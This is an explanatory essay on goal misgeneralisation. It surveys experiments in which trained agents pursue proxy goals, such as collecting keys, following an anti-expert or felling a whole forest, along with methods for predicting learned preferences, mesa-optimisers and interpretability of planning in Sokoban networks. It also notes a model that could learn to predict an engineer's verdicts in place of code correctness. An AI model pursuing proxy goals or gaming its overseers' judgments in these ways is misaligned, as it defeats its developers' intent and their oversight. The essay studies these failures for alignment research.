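In each of these games, one feature had matched the intended goal perfectly or almost perfectly throughout training. The team's last game, a maze containing keys and chests, had no such perfect match. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests.

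If there are ten keys and five chests, the agent needs only five of the keys, and fetching the others wastes time. The trained agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying.

Koch and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. "Collect all the keys, then open the chests" fits many of the runs about as well. Under either description, the agent had come to pursue keys, which were originally only a means to its reward. The failure is milder than in CoinRun because the agent still opened some chests, except when it got stuck on the pictures of keys.

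### Agents that change their own surroundings

In all these experiments, a researcher moved something or changed the numbers. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes two agents that created the unfamiliar situation themselves.

One agent played on a small grid with apples, shields and monsters. It gained a point for each apple and lost a point whenever a monster caught it without a shield. If it had a shield, the collision destroyed both the shield and the monster. The best strategy was to focus on shields while monsters remained, then on apples.

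The researchers trained some agents in games of 25 steps and tested them in games of 200. In the first 25 steps there were nearly always monsters on the grid, so shields were nearly always useful. Later in the longer games, the agents had often destroyed every monster. Agents trained on short games still collected shields skilfully, although the shields no longer protected them from anything. They ended up with more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step games.

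These agents had more information than the CoinRun agent. During training, they had earned points for apples but never for picking up a shield. Perhaps for that reason, they failed only partially. As the game went on, they behaved somewhere between an agent that always prefers shields and one that prefers them only when there are monsters. Agents trained on games of 100 steps, long enough to include some time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on games of 200.

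The other agent earned a point for each tree it chopped down. It lived on a grid with room for ten trees, and new ones grew more quickly when there were more trees left. It learned as it went along in a single endless game, so there was no separate test, and nobody reset the grid if things went badly. *Goal Misgeneralization* gives the formula for the chance of a new tree, from which one can work out what the agent was up against:

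| Trees left | Chance of a new tree at each step |
|---|---|
| 9 | 29% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 0 | 0.0001% |

A new tree would take about 12 steps on average to appear if one was left standing, but about a million if none were.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped trees, so the grid was usually full. At this stage, getting better at chopping always earned it more reward. Then it learned to chop trees even when only one to three were left, and in most copies of the game it cut down the whole forest. Its reward fell to almost nothing and stayed there for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the last few trees alone, and later to wait until there were at least seven before chopping much. When the researchers changed the rules so that no tree could grow on an empty grid, the agent still destroyed the forest and never recovered.

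*Goal Misgeneralization* interprets the middle period as pursuit of the wrong goal, which was to chop trees as fast as possible instead of sustainably. Another reasonable interpretation is that the agent may have been trying to get as much wood as it could over time, but hadn't learned that trees grow from other trees. That would be a gap in its knowledge. The agent's eventual recovery fits both interpretations. The experiment still shows how an agent's growing skill can take it out of the conditions in which its behaviour worked, even when nothing outside the agent changes.

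### Following the anti-expert

DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team came across a case of capabilities generalising without goals while studying a different problem. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the team trained agents to learn from a demonstration, as a person might learn a route by following someone who knows it.

The agent lived in a hilly 3D world with obstacles and several coloured spheres. It had to visit the spheres in a repeating order that it did not know at the start. It gained a point for each correct sphere and lost one for each wrong one, and the first sphere it entered always earned a point. Either direction round the cycle counted as correct, so with five spheres, a random order had a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

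During training, a bot that knew the order was often present. The agent wasn't rewarded for following the bot itself, but doing so was an easy way to earn points. The bot sometimes disappeared, so the agent also had to remember the route, and it became very good at this. In 1,000 trials with demonstrations in both directions, every complete circuit the agent made went in the direction it had seen.

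*Goal Misgeneralization* paired this agent with a new partner, an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent easily followed it around the obstacles and kept losing points. Its observations included its recent rewards, so it had enough information to notice that something was wrong. Ideally, it would have stopped following after the first penalty and tried a different order.

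The researchers also tested the agent with its view turned upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1, partly because the first sphere is always worth a point. But with the anti-expert, the agent scored far below zero.

This is the clearest comparison of the two failures in these experiments, because the same trained network produced both. It did about as badly as an untrained agent when it lost its competence, and much worse when it stayed competent but followed the wrong guide. The size of the difference depends on the scoring. CoinRun had no penalty for running past the coin, so an agent that reached the wrong end of the level scored no worse than one that got stuck.

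It is less clear that the agent could have done what the designers wanted. The DeepMind team report that it could not solve the task when the bot was absent from the start. Under the retraining test in *Goal Misgeneralization*, this could be a failure of capability, because the agent needed to be able to work out an unknown order by trial and error. Another of the team's agents learned to do this in a simpler world, so the task was not beyond this kind of network. But neither paper reports how much tuning the agent that followed the anti-expert would have needed to learn it.

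Even so, inability to find the right order can't explain why the agent kept following its partner, because it could have stood still and lost no more points. So "follow the partner" describes its behaviour better than "earn points but fail to work out how".

The DeepMind team had already seen something similar. When a bot demonstrated a wrong route and then disappeared, the agent kept repeating that route. The team called this unsurprising because the agent had trained only with near-perfect experts. They suggested training it with partners of varying quality so that it could learn whom to follow.

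### How far the results reach

These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation can happen in trained agents, but they give little evidence of how often it does. *Goal Misgeneralization* acknowledges that many of its examples were deliberately designed to produce the failure, and suggests a fairer way to measure how often it occurs. Researchers could list the features that stay fixed during training, vary them one at a time, and count how many of the changes lead the agent to pursue the wrong goal. The examples cannot supply that figure, because researchers had good reason to choose changes they expected to cause the failure.

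Some of these examples are more artificial than others. Koch's team chose to put the cheese in the corner, but the standard version of CoinRun already had the coin at the end of every level. Many people had trained agents on it without intending to study this problem. DeepMind's agent learned to follow its partner during a project about something else. In the CoinRun and DeepMind cases, the training came from ordinary research, and only the test that revealed the problem was specially designed.

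The tests may seem unfair, because an agent trained on levels where the coin is always at the end has no way to know that the coin is what matters. Koch and colleagues accept that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to work this out, but argue that more realistic training will have the same problem, since it will also contain features that reliably accompany the reward and later stop doing so. The 2% result suggests that varying such a feature during training can partly address this, at least in small games where someone knows which feature to vary. The monster game shows that the problem can persist even when the relevant information is available.

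The agents were also very limited. Koch's agents had no memory, so they chose each move from the current picture alone, and the paper does not claim that any of them searched through possible plans. *Goal Misgeneralization* also includes some language-model examples, but its game agents offer no evidence of planning either.

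## Why does training leave the goal open, and can the learned goal be predicted?

Training rewards an agent for what it does, so training cannot distinguish between two goals that lead to the same actions in every training situation. Which goal the agent learns depends on the design of its network, the training method and chance. Even so, in a simple maze world, researchers could predict most of an agent's later choices between objects from the objects it had trained on.

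### Two networks with the same score

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, usually written θ. *Goal Misgeneralization* attributes the problem to two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, that both do well in training but behave differently afterwards. Suppose θ₁ makes the delivery robot look for the parcel desk and θ₂ makes it look for a red door. In the simulator, the robot delivers 97 parcels out of 100 with either setting. The training algorithm uses only the rewards, which are identical, so if it reaches θ₂ first, nothing in the data moves it to θ₁. In the new building, the robot delivers 96 parcels with θ₁ and 2 with θ₂.

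Usually, more than two goals fit the training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) calls all of these goals together the "training-compatible goal set". A reward function belongs to the set if, in every situation the agent visited during training, the trained agent takes the best action according to that function. For CoinRun, the set includes reward functions for reaching the coin and others for reaching the end of the level.

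Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this into a short proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under all the training conditions. Suppose a training method might produce any agent that is optimal under those conditions. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that leads to very bad results under other conditions, the method might produce an agent that pursues the bad goal.

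The proof follows almost directly from the definitions and shows only that the bad outcome is possible. Its main assumption is that the training method has no bias toward any of the agents that perform equally well. Real training methods do have such biases, which could make the bad outcome rarer or more common.

In another example from Friedl and colleagues, a model learns to label pieces of code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in the training data is right, the model may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. The two predictions differ only when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, the ambiguity disappears, but training favours the wrong goal, because only a model that predicts the engineer's verdicts can get the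 highest score.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* shows that a wrong goal can survive training even when it scores slightly lower than the intended goal, if training only comes close to the highest possible average reward.

### Two conditions that are easy to meet

Langosco and colleagues suggest two conditions that are necessary for goal misgeneralisation:

- Training must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills. A robot that had practised in only one corridor could memorise a sequence of turns, and it would simply break down in a new building.
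- There must be a proxy goal that goes along with the intended goal in training and comes apart from it later. Without one, an agent that did well in training and kept its skills would go on doing what its designers wanted.

An agent can meet both conditions and still learn the intended goal. The delivery robot's simulator had varied corridors and a misleading red door, but θ₁ was still a possible result. The conditions are also easy to meet. Langosco and colleagues point out that almost every real-world problem needs diverse training and that complex environments are full of proxies. They conclude that the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

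Chance also affects which goal an agent learns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line in a maze, changing only the random seed, which set each network's starting parameters and the levels it practised on. They then gave the agents choices between pairs of other objects. One agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, yet still navigated very well. Testing only a few agents would probably have missed it. Inductive bias can therefore explain what most agents learn without determining what a particular agent learns.

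### Why a proxy can be easier to learn

Langosco and colleagues expect the proxies that agents learn to be easier to learn than the intended goal, for two reasons. A proxy may depend on simpler features. For example, a red door is a large patch of a single colour, whereas a parcel desk looks much like any other desk. A proxy may also be denser, meaning the agent achieves it more often. In the game with keys and chests, the agent picked up keys on the way to its reward, so it had frequent chances to learn that keys were useful.

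The critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward, probably explains why the frequency of keys matters even though the training algorithm gave no reward for them. Once the critic has learned that an agent holding a key will probably open a chest soon, its prediction rises whenever the agent picks up a key. The algorithm then makes the moves that led to the key more likely, even before the agent opens a chest.

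A proxy can even help an agent do better at the intended goal. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), simulated a bird looking for worms in three dead-end corridors. One corridor always had a worm at its end, and when the bird ate it, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird could see the worm only when they were on the same square. Its fitness, the quantity the researchers cared about, was the number of worms it ate in 10,000 steps.

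The bird planned its moves with a learned model of its world, but the model was built on the false assumption that the bird's current observations were all it needed to know. The researchers searched for the reward function that would lead this limited agent to eat the most worms. The candidates combined a reward for eating with a reward for doing something the bird had not done recently in the same place.

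| Reward given to the agent | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| For eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moved at random | 60.5 |
| Best combination, mostly for doing something not done recently | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, because its model predicted food in places where it had eaten before. A reward for novelty kept it exploring. Singh and colleagues attribute this advantage to the agent's limitations. An agent with enough time, a suitable representation of its world and a learning method that reliably found the best policy would do as well as possible with only the reward for eating.

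The experiment is only indirect evidence about goal misgeneralisation, because an outer search chose the bird's reward function by testing how many worms each candidate led to. In CoinRun, by contrast, the agent received the correct reward throughout, and the proxy emerged in its policy. In both cases, the most direct statement of a goal may not be the easiest one for a limited learner to learn from.

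### The comparison with evolution

The bird experiment resembles an old comparison between AI training and evolution. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, a blog post that criticises the comparison, summarises the usual argument in three steps: (1) evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes; (2) humans do not try to maximise it, and many use contraception; (3) developers should therefore not expect an AI system to explicitly pursue what they optimise it for. The post calls the first step technically incorrect and the second misleading. Its alternative title states almost the opposite lesson, that evolution suggests "robust rather than fragile generalization".

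Another post, *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, raises a more damaging objection. Evolution selects genomes, and each genome builds a brain that then learns over a lifetime. AI training adjusts the equivalent of the brain directly. The post argues that no genome could reliably make every adult care about something as abstract as genetic fitness, whatever happened to them as they grew up. Evolution's failure to produce such people would then be weak evidence about whether developers can instil a goal by adjusting a network's parameters.

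Singh and colleagues' result answers part of this objection. Their outer search could have chosen a reward for eating alone, but the bird ate more worms when the reward was mostly for novelty. So a selection process may favour a proxy even when it could specify the real target. But the experiment, like evolution, has two levels, a search over reward functions and an agent that learns from them, while ordinary reinforcement learning has only one. The result therefore makes the account of evolution more plausible but doesn't show that it applies to AI.

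It is also unclear how badly evolution failed. The second post argues that most people do want a future with people like themselves in it, so they are partly aligned with the target. A commenter replied that the number of children people have is easy to measure, and is far better than chance but far below the maximum. The disagreement is mostly about how much mismatch should count as failure.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts a weak version of the argument, that a process selecting for one thing can produce something with a different goal. The game experiments now show this more directly, so the comparison with evolution adds little. As another commenter noted, the underlying argument does not need evolution. We cannot tell from a good training score how a network achieves it, and the two settings of the delivery robot's parameters are enough to show why that matters.

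### Training 298 agents to see what they would choose

If inductive bias determines which goal an agent learns, we may be able to predict the goal by measuring the bias. Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young tried this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026. Their agents navigated small mazes, each containing a goal object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step, so it did best by taking a short route.

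The researchers trained one agent on each of 12 goals, which were a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue. They then trained copies of these agents, each on one of eight second goals, which gave 96 more. The main analysis uses these 108 agents. Another 190 agents had a second, worthless object in the maze for at least part of their training, which brought the total to 298.

For the test, Brown and Young added the colour green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They put every agent in 100 mazes with each pair and recorded which object, if either, it reached first within 200 steps. Each agent had seen at most a few of these pairs in training, so its choices between the others might have been erratic.

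To find out, the researchers gave each object an Elo score for each agent. Chess organisations use the same system to rank players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the probability that the agent chooses A is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

Suppose an agent's scores are 300 for a red cross, 100 for a blue cross and −100 for a black ring. The two crosses differ by 200, so the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.32, and the probability of choosing the red cross over the blue one is 1/1.32, or about 76%. The blue cross and the ring also differ by 200, so the agent should choose the blue cross over the ring 76% of the time. The red cross and the ring differ by 400, so the agent should choose the red cross 91% of the time. The prediction for this third pair could easily be wrong, because no set of scores would fit an agent that had the first two preferences but usually chose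 the ring over the red cross.

Brown and Young calculated the scores from three-quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores identified the object that the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding those without a reasonably clear preference, where the agent's choice rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. The agents had fairly consistent preferences between objects, although nothing in their training required this.

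### Early goals persist and can block later ones

The agents' preferences depended on all of their training. One agent, trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, came to value crosses but kept a strong preference for blue objects and for diamonds, though neither was rewarded in the second stage. Two-stage agents generally showed the same pattern.

When the two goals had a feature in common, the first goal interfered with learning the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross, and its preference for red became stronger instead. An agent that already went to red objects could earn most of the reward in the second stage without learning anything about crosses. In some such cases, the agents' performance did not drop when the goal changed. Reversing the order of two goals could change the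 final preferences considerably if the goals shared a feature, but made little difference if they didn't.

The delivery robot's earlier training could therefore matter as much as its latest training. If the company had first trained it to find red doors for another job, later training with a desk beside a red door might teach it very little about desks.

### Simulating how preferences form

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its list of training goals alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden ("latent") numbers, w, one for each colour and shape. An object's value v is φ · Sw, where φ marks its colour and shape. S, a table of numbers, controls how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others.

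The method simulates training by changing w in small steps to increase this quantity:

J = Π + τ · h(Π), where Π = e^v / (1 + e^v)

Here Π is the probability that the simulated agent reaches its goal rather than nothing, and h is entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is highest when Π is one half. The number τ sets the weight given to entropy, which prevents the agent from becoming perfectly reliable. J stops increasing when v reaches 1/τ. The best fit for τ was 0.698, so v, the value of a goal, levels off at about 1.43, where the agent reaches the goal 81% of the time.

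A simplified calculation shows how this reproduces the experimental findings. If every feature starts at 0 and all features learn equally fast without affecting one another, training on a red diamond raises "red" and "diamond" equally until they add up to 1.43. When training switches to a red cross, the object is already worth 0.72 because it is red, so "red" and "cross" share only the remaining 0.72.

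| Simulated training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Red cross | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |

"Diamond" keeps its value through the second stage because nothing reduces it. "Red" becomes stronger, and "cross" gets half the value it would have had without the earlier training. Psychologists have long known of a similar effect in animals, called blocking, and the researchers based their method partly on models of animal learning.

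The real method allows features to be unequal. It has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents: 55 in S, plus τ and a starting value for w. The researchers fitted these numbers to the agents' observed choices, measuring error by KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted and observed probabilities are identical. They also tested versions that ignored part of each agent's history.

| Method | Error on all agents | Error on agents left out of the fitting | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
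|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Treating every outcome as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The error was hardly higher for agents left out of the fitting, so the method had not just memorised its data. It also did fairly well on two-stage agents when fitted only to one-stage agents. Using only the last stage was clearly worse, but ignoring the order of the stages made little difference overall. Order effects are real, but they explain only a small part of the variation.

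Fitting a separate score to every object for every agent, using the same choices that were to be predicted, gave an error of 0.092. Latent policy gradients closes nearly four-fifths of the gap in error between assigning equal probabilities and that limit. It predicted the preferred object correctly in 88% of clear cases when reaching neither object was a possible outcome, and in 79% when only the two objects were compared. The 79% is more comparable to the 89.7% for Elo scores, which also compare only two objects. An agent's other choices therefore predict its preferences better than its training history does, but its history is still very informative.

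These predictions are for a very small world. All the agents used the same network design and training algorithm, and the method needed data from many similar agents before it could predict a new one. The researchers trained only one agent per training history, so they did not measure how much chance matters when the history stays the same. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that chance can matter a lot.

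### Shape or colour?

In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. In the 2022 maze, an agent trained on a yellow line had usually gone to a yellow gem instead of a red line, which suggested that colour had more influence.

The particular features probably explain part of the difference. In the fitted model, the strengths of the features used in training goals were as follows:

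| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Three of the four shapes are stronger than any colour, but the diamond is weaker than blue or red. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and cared only weakly about diamonds. Someone who tested only the red diamond would have concluded that colour matters more than shape. The 2022 experiment tested only one combination, so the two results may not conflict. Black may have been so weak because the maze walls were also black.

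Visibility is another likely cause. In the largest of the 2022 mazes, each square was only two or three pixels wide in the image the agent received, too small to show much of an object's shape, compared with 16 pixels in the 2026 mazes. But the preference for the yellow gem persisted when Ramanauskas and Şimşek kept the objects visible, and it seemed to come largely from yellow being a mixture of red and green. The objects in the 2026 mazes were red, green and blue, with no such mixtures.

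Brown and Young attribute their result to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, which process images by scanning them with small filters. Earlier studies had found that these networks classify objects by shape more than colour. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 2022 agents also used convolutional networks. But the two networks had different designs, and the mazes had different backgrounds. Separating the effects of these differences would require training both networks on the same objects in the same mazes, with many random seeds for each.

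## What difference does it make if the agent plans?

Planning can make a wrong goal more harmful, because an agent that compares possible futures can find new ways to reach that goal. Better predictions can make the results worse for such an agent, though they would help one with the right goal. Researchers have found plans inside trained networks and changed the agents' behaviour by editing those plans, but the goals behind them have been harder to find.

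### The parts of a planner

A plan is a sequence of future actions that an agent represents before carrying it out. A typical planning agent has three parts:

- a model of how the world responds to actions
- a measure of value, which scores the outcomes that the model predicts
- a search, which generates possible plans and chooses one that scores well

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) illustrates these parts with PlaNet, an agent that Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2018. At each step, PlaNet estimates the current state of the world from its observations and generates many sequences of actions. A transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), predicts each state s_t from the state and action before it, and a reward model, p(r_t | s_t), predicts the reward r_t in that state. PlaNet adds up the predicted rewards for each sequence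 and uses the totals to refine its plans before it acts.

If the delivery robot were a planner, any of these parts could be at fault. Its model might show an open corridor where there is a wall, or its search might stop before it found a route. Either would be a failure of competence. If its value measure gave the highest score to the red door, it would have the wrong goal. Engineers may not be able to tell from behaviour alone which part is at fault, but if the planner has separate parts, they can check what each one predicts.

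### Better predictions, worse results

Ngo and colleagues use this kind of agent to explain why capability misgeneralisation and goal misgeneralisation need different treatment. Improving the transition model would probably reduce capability misgeneralisation. But if the reward model is systematically biased, a better transition model could increase goal misgeneralisation, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

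Suppose a construction company has a self-driving truck that chooses where to tip a load of soil. On earlier jobs, flat open ground was always a good place to tip, so the truck learned to value it. Site X is flat and open but is a protected wetland, so it is worth 10 on the truck's proxy measure and −10 to the company. Site Y, a disused quarry, is worth 6 on both measures. A trip that reaches neither site is worth 0.

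The truck chooses a site by multiplying each site's value by the chance of getting there. It reaches whichever site it chooses 30% of the time with a poor model of mud and slopes, and 90% of the time with a better one.

| Value measure | Chance of arriving | Truck's estimate for X | Truck's estimate for Y | Choice | Average result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 30% | 3 | 1.8 | X | −3 |
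| Proxy | 90% | 9 | 5.4 | X | −9 |
| Correct | 30% | −3 | 1.8 | Y | 1.8 |
| Correct | 90% | −9 | 5.4 | Y | 5.4 |

The better model triples the company's gain if the truck has the correct measure, and triples its loss if the truck has the proxy.

Improving a skill can also change which site the truck chooses. Suppose the truck has the proxy measure and can reach the quarry 90% of the time, but the wetland only 50% of the time. Its estimates are 5.4 for the quarry and 5 for the wetland, so it goes to the quarry and the company gains 5.4 on average. If engineers then improve its driving on soft ground so that it reaches the wetland 90% of the time too, it switches to the wetland and the company loses 9 on average. The truck had the wrong measure before the upgrade, but tests at that point would have shown it going to the quarry, which was the right choice.

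The argument applies only to errors in a value measure that change the agent's choice. If the proxy had valued the wetland at 5, the truck in the table would still have chosen the quarry, and a better model would have helped. This is why Ngo and colleagues say only that a better model could make matters worse.

### Targets that do not exist

Some planners use a learned generator to propose targets, such as a situation to reach on the way to the final goal. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the generator proposes a target that the agent cannot reach.

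Suppose the truck has the correct value measure, but its generator proposes Site Z, a huge dry quarry that would be worth 20 to everyone but doesn't exist. If the truck wrongly estimates that it has a 50% chance of getting there, it values the trip at 10, compared with 5.4 for Site Y, so it sets off for Site Z and never delivers the soil.

Zhao and colleagues built a small game to study such errors. The agent has to collect a sword and a shield, avoid lava, and then defeat a monster. It cannot put either item down once it has picked it up. A generator can propose two kinds of impossible target here:

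- a situation that can never occur in the game, such as a picture of the grid with no agent in it
- a situation that does occur, but that the agent can no longer reach, such as having no sword after it has picked one up

In one example, an agent that already has both items plans to reach the monster by first passing through a situation where it has neither.

This happens because such planners score a target by summing the reward they expect on the way and the value of being there. If the target is unreachable, the agent will never be in the situation it has valued, but that value can still be high enough to make the target score above every realistic plan.

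The researchers' remedy is a separate evaluator that learns how many steps the agent needs to reach a target. After each move from a state s to a state s′, it updates its estimate D for a target g:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

The estimate is 0 once the agent has reached the target, and infinite if the game ends somewhere else. For a target three steps away, it settles at 3. For an unreachable target there is no 0 to count from, so repeated updates push the estimate towards infinity, and the planner can reject the target. The evaluator must also be trained on targets that the generator produces. If it learned only from situations the agent had experienced, it could make the same mistakes as the planner. In controlled experiments with several kinds of agent, adding the evaluator significantly reduced the pursuit of impossible targets.

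Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, discusses these delusions in connection with goal misgeneralisation, and the two failures can be hard to tell apart. The truck's measure of what is worth achieving is correct, but it has a false belief about what it can reach. Site Z is the wrong destination for the next hour, so somebody who watched the truck drive skilfully towards an empty field might well conclude that it had the wrong goal.

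Looking at how a better model changes the agent's behaviour helps to classify such cases. If the truck learned that it could not reach Site Z, it would go to the quarry that exists. The same kind of improvement made the truck with the proxy measure do more damage. By this standard, pursuing a hallucinated target is a failure of capability, even when the agent does so with great skill.

### A wrong goal without a search

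PlaNet's designers built it to search. Hubinger and colleagues asked whether training could produce a search that nobody had designed. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for network parameters that score well. If the network it produces is also an optimiser, that network is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective it uses in its search is its mesa-objective.

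The definition depends on what happens inside a system. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so. The person who designed the cap did the searching. Similarly, a network may be very good at a task without comparing any options itself, because training found good parameters for it.

Goal misgeneralisation doesn't require a mesa-optimiser, because its definitions concern what an agent does and what it could easily learn to do. The CoinRun agent kept moving right even after it had passed the point where its critic assigned the highest value. A rule such as "go right and jump over obstacles" would explain this without the agent comparing plans. The delivery robot could likewise reach the stairwell by turning towards the largest patch of red and steering round obstacles.

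Planning matters when a simple rule, such as steering towards red, stops working. Suppose someone locks the corridor that leads to the red door. A robot that simply steers towards red gets stuck at the lock and fails to reach its wrong goal. A robot that plans might take the lift to the floor below, walk to the stairwell and climb up to the door from the other side. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimiser to keep pursuing its mesa-objective in new situations because it calculates its actions from that objective. They add in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals.

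### A plan inside a puzzle-solving network

In 2022, Ngo and colleagues considered it an open question how far existing networks had learned to plan without a built-in planner. They expected such planning to become more common, partly because it uses limited data efficiently.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to achieve goals many steps away, even if it often fails, must have learned an accurate model of its world, which is one part of a planner. The proof includes an algorithm that recovers this model from the agent's policy. The result covers agents that can take on different goals, and it guarantees almost nothing about agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. It also doesn't show where the model is, and the information could be spread throughout a network with no separate model, value measure or search.

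The most detailed evidence about learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play it by trial and error, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. The network passes information through its layers several times before each move and keeps a memory between moves. The researchers concluded that it was planning because it played very well and improved substantially when given extra time to compute.

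In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained simple probes to read from the activity of a network of this kind which way each box would move from each square. The probes correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

To check whether the network used this information, the researchers also edited its activity. For example, if the network planned to push a box right from some square, they might change the planned direction to up. Across 24,000 cases from hard puzzles, the edit changed the box's direction as intended 49.3% of the time. Some edits failed because they would have pushed the box into an obvious dead end, which the network avoided. The researchers therefore also tried all three alternative directions in each case and counted a success if any of them worked without causing such a dead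 end, which raised the success rate to 82.5%. The second figure is more generous because each case gets three chances, but both are good evidence that the network uses the plan.

Edits to the agent's own planned path worked much less often, 7.1% of the time on average and 20.7% by the generous count. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually replaced the bad plan with a better one and followed it.

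Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a similar network at about the same time. They required a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be guided by them when it acts. To test whether plans guided the network's actions, they made puzzles with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route, so the researchers edited its plan to favour the long one. The table gives the percentage of puzzles it solved by the long route after edits in its last layer.

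| What the researchers redirected | Edits based on the plan | Random edits of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's route | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These puzzles were simpler than the ones in the 2024 study, which may be one reason why the edits worked so well.

Both groups found that plans improve when the agent has more time to compute before acting. When Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for the first five steps, the plans they could read from it became more accurate. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from such pauses only once its internal plans were well developed. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their agent sometimes walked in circles before touching a box, which gave it more time to plan. When they let it compute for six steps before moving, about 75% of the early circles disappeared.

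The planning skill also extended to larger puzzles. The network's final stage could accept only the grid size used in training, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes that read the next move directly. With the rest of the network not retrained, it solved 64 of 484 puzzles that were both taller and wider than those in training, compared with 221 of 486 that were no larger. It solved simple zigzag puzzles up to 15 by 15 but failed on bigger ones, however long it had to think.

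### Does the network search?

A network can have a plan without having compared several. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that their network did not do this. It sometimes revised a plan, but they found no sign that it held several plans at once or represented a plan's value. Also, the puzzles that took the network longer were not the ones where a standard search program had to examine more positions.

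Bush and colleagues were more inclined to call it search. In their pictures of the network's activity, several plans grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed when a route turned out to be blocked. They acknowledge that these pictures are qualitative evidence.

In a second, much more detailed study of the network from 2024, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without probes. Many of the network's channels, which are grids of numbers matching the squares of the puzzle, each stand for one direction. A high number on a square means that a box or the agent will move that way from there. When the researchers erased the information that the 59 path-related channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing it from the other 37 channels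 reduced the share by only 10.5%.

From the connections between these channels, the researchers worked out how the network builds a plan:

1. It marks short pieces of path next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Small filters extend each piece by a square at a time. They contain part of a model of the world, because they encode where each move leads.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it if it leads nowhere.
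4. Where two paths conflict, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

The researchers found the same mechanisms in four other networks that they trained from different random starting points. Understanding these mechanisms also gave them some control over the skill. When they multiplied the strength of the path-extending filters by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 ones.

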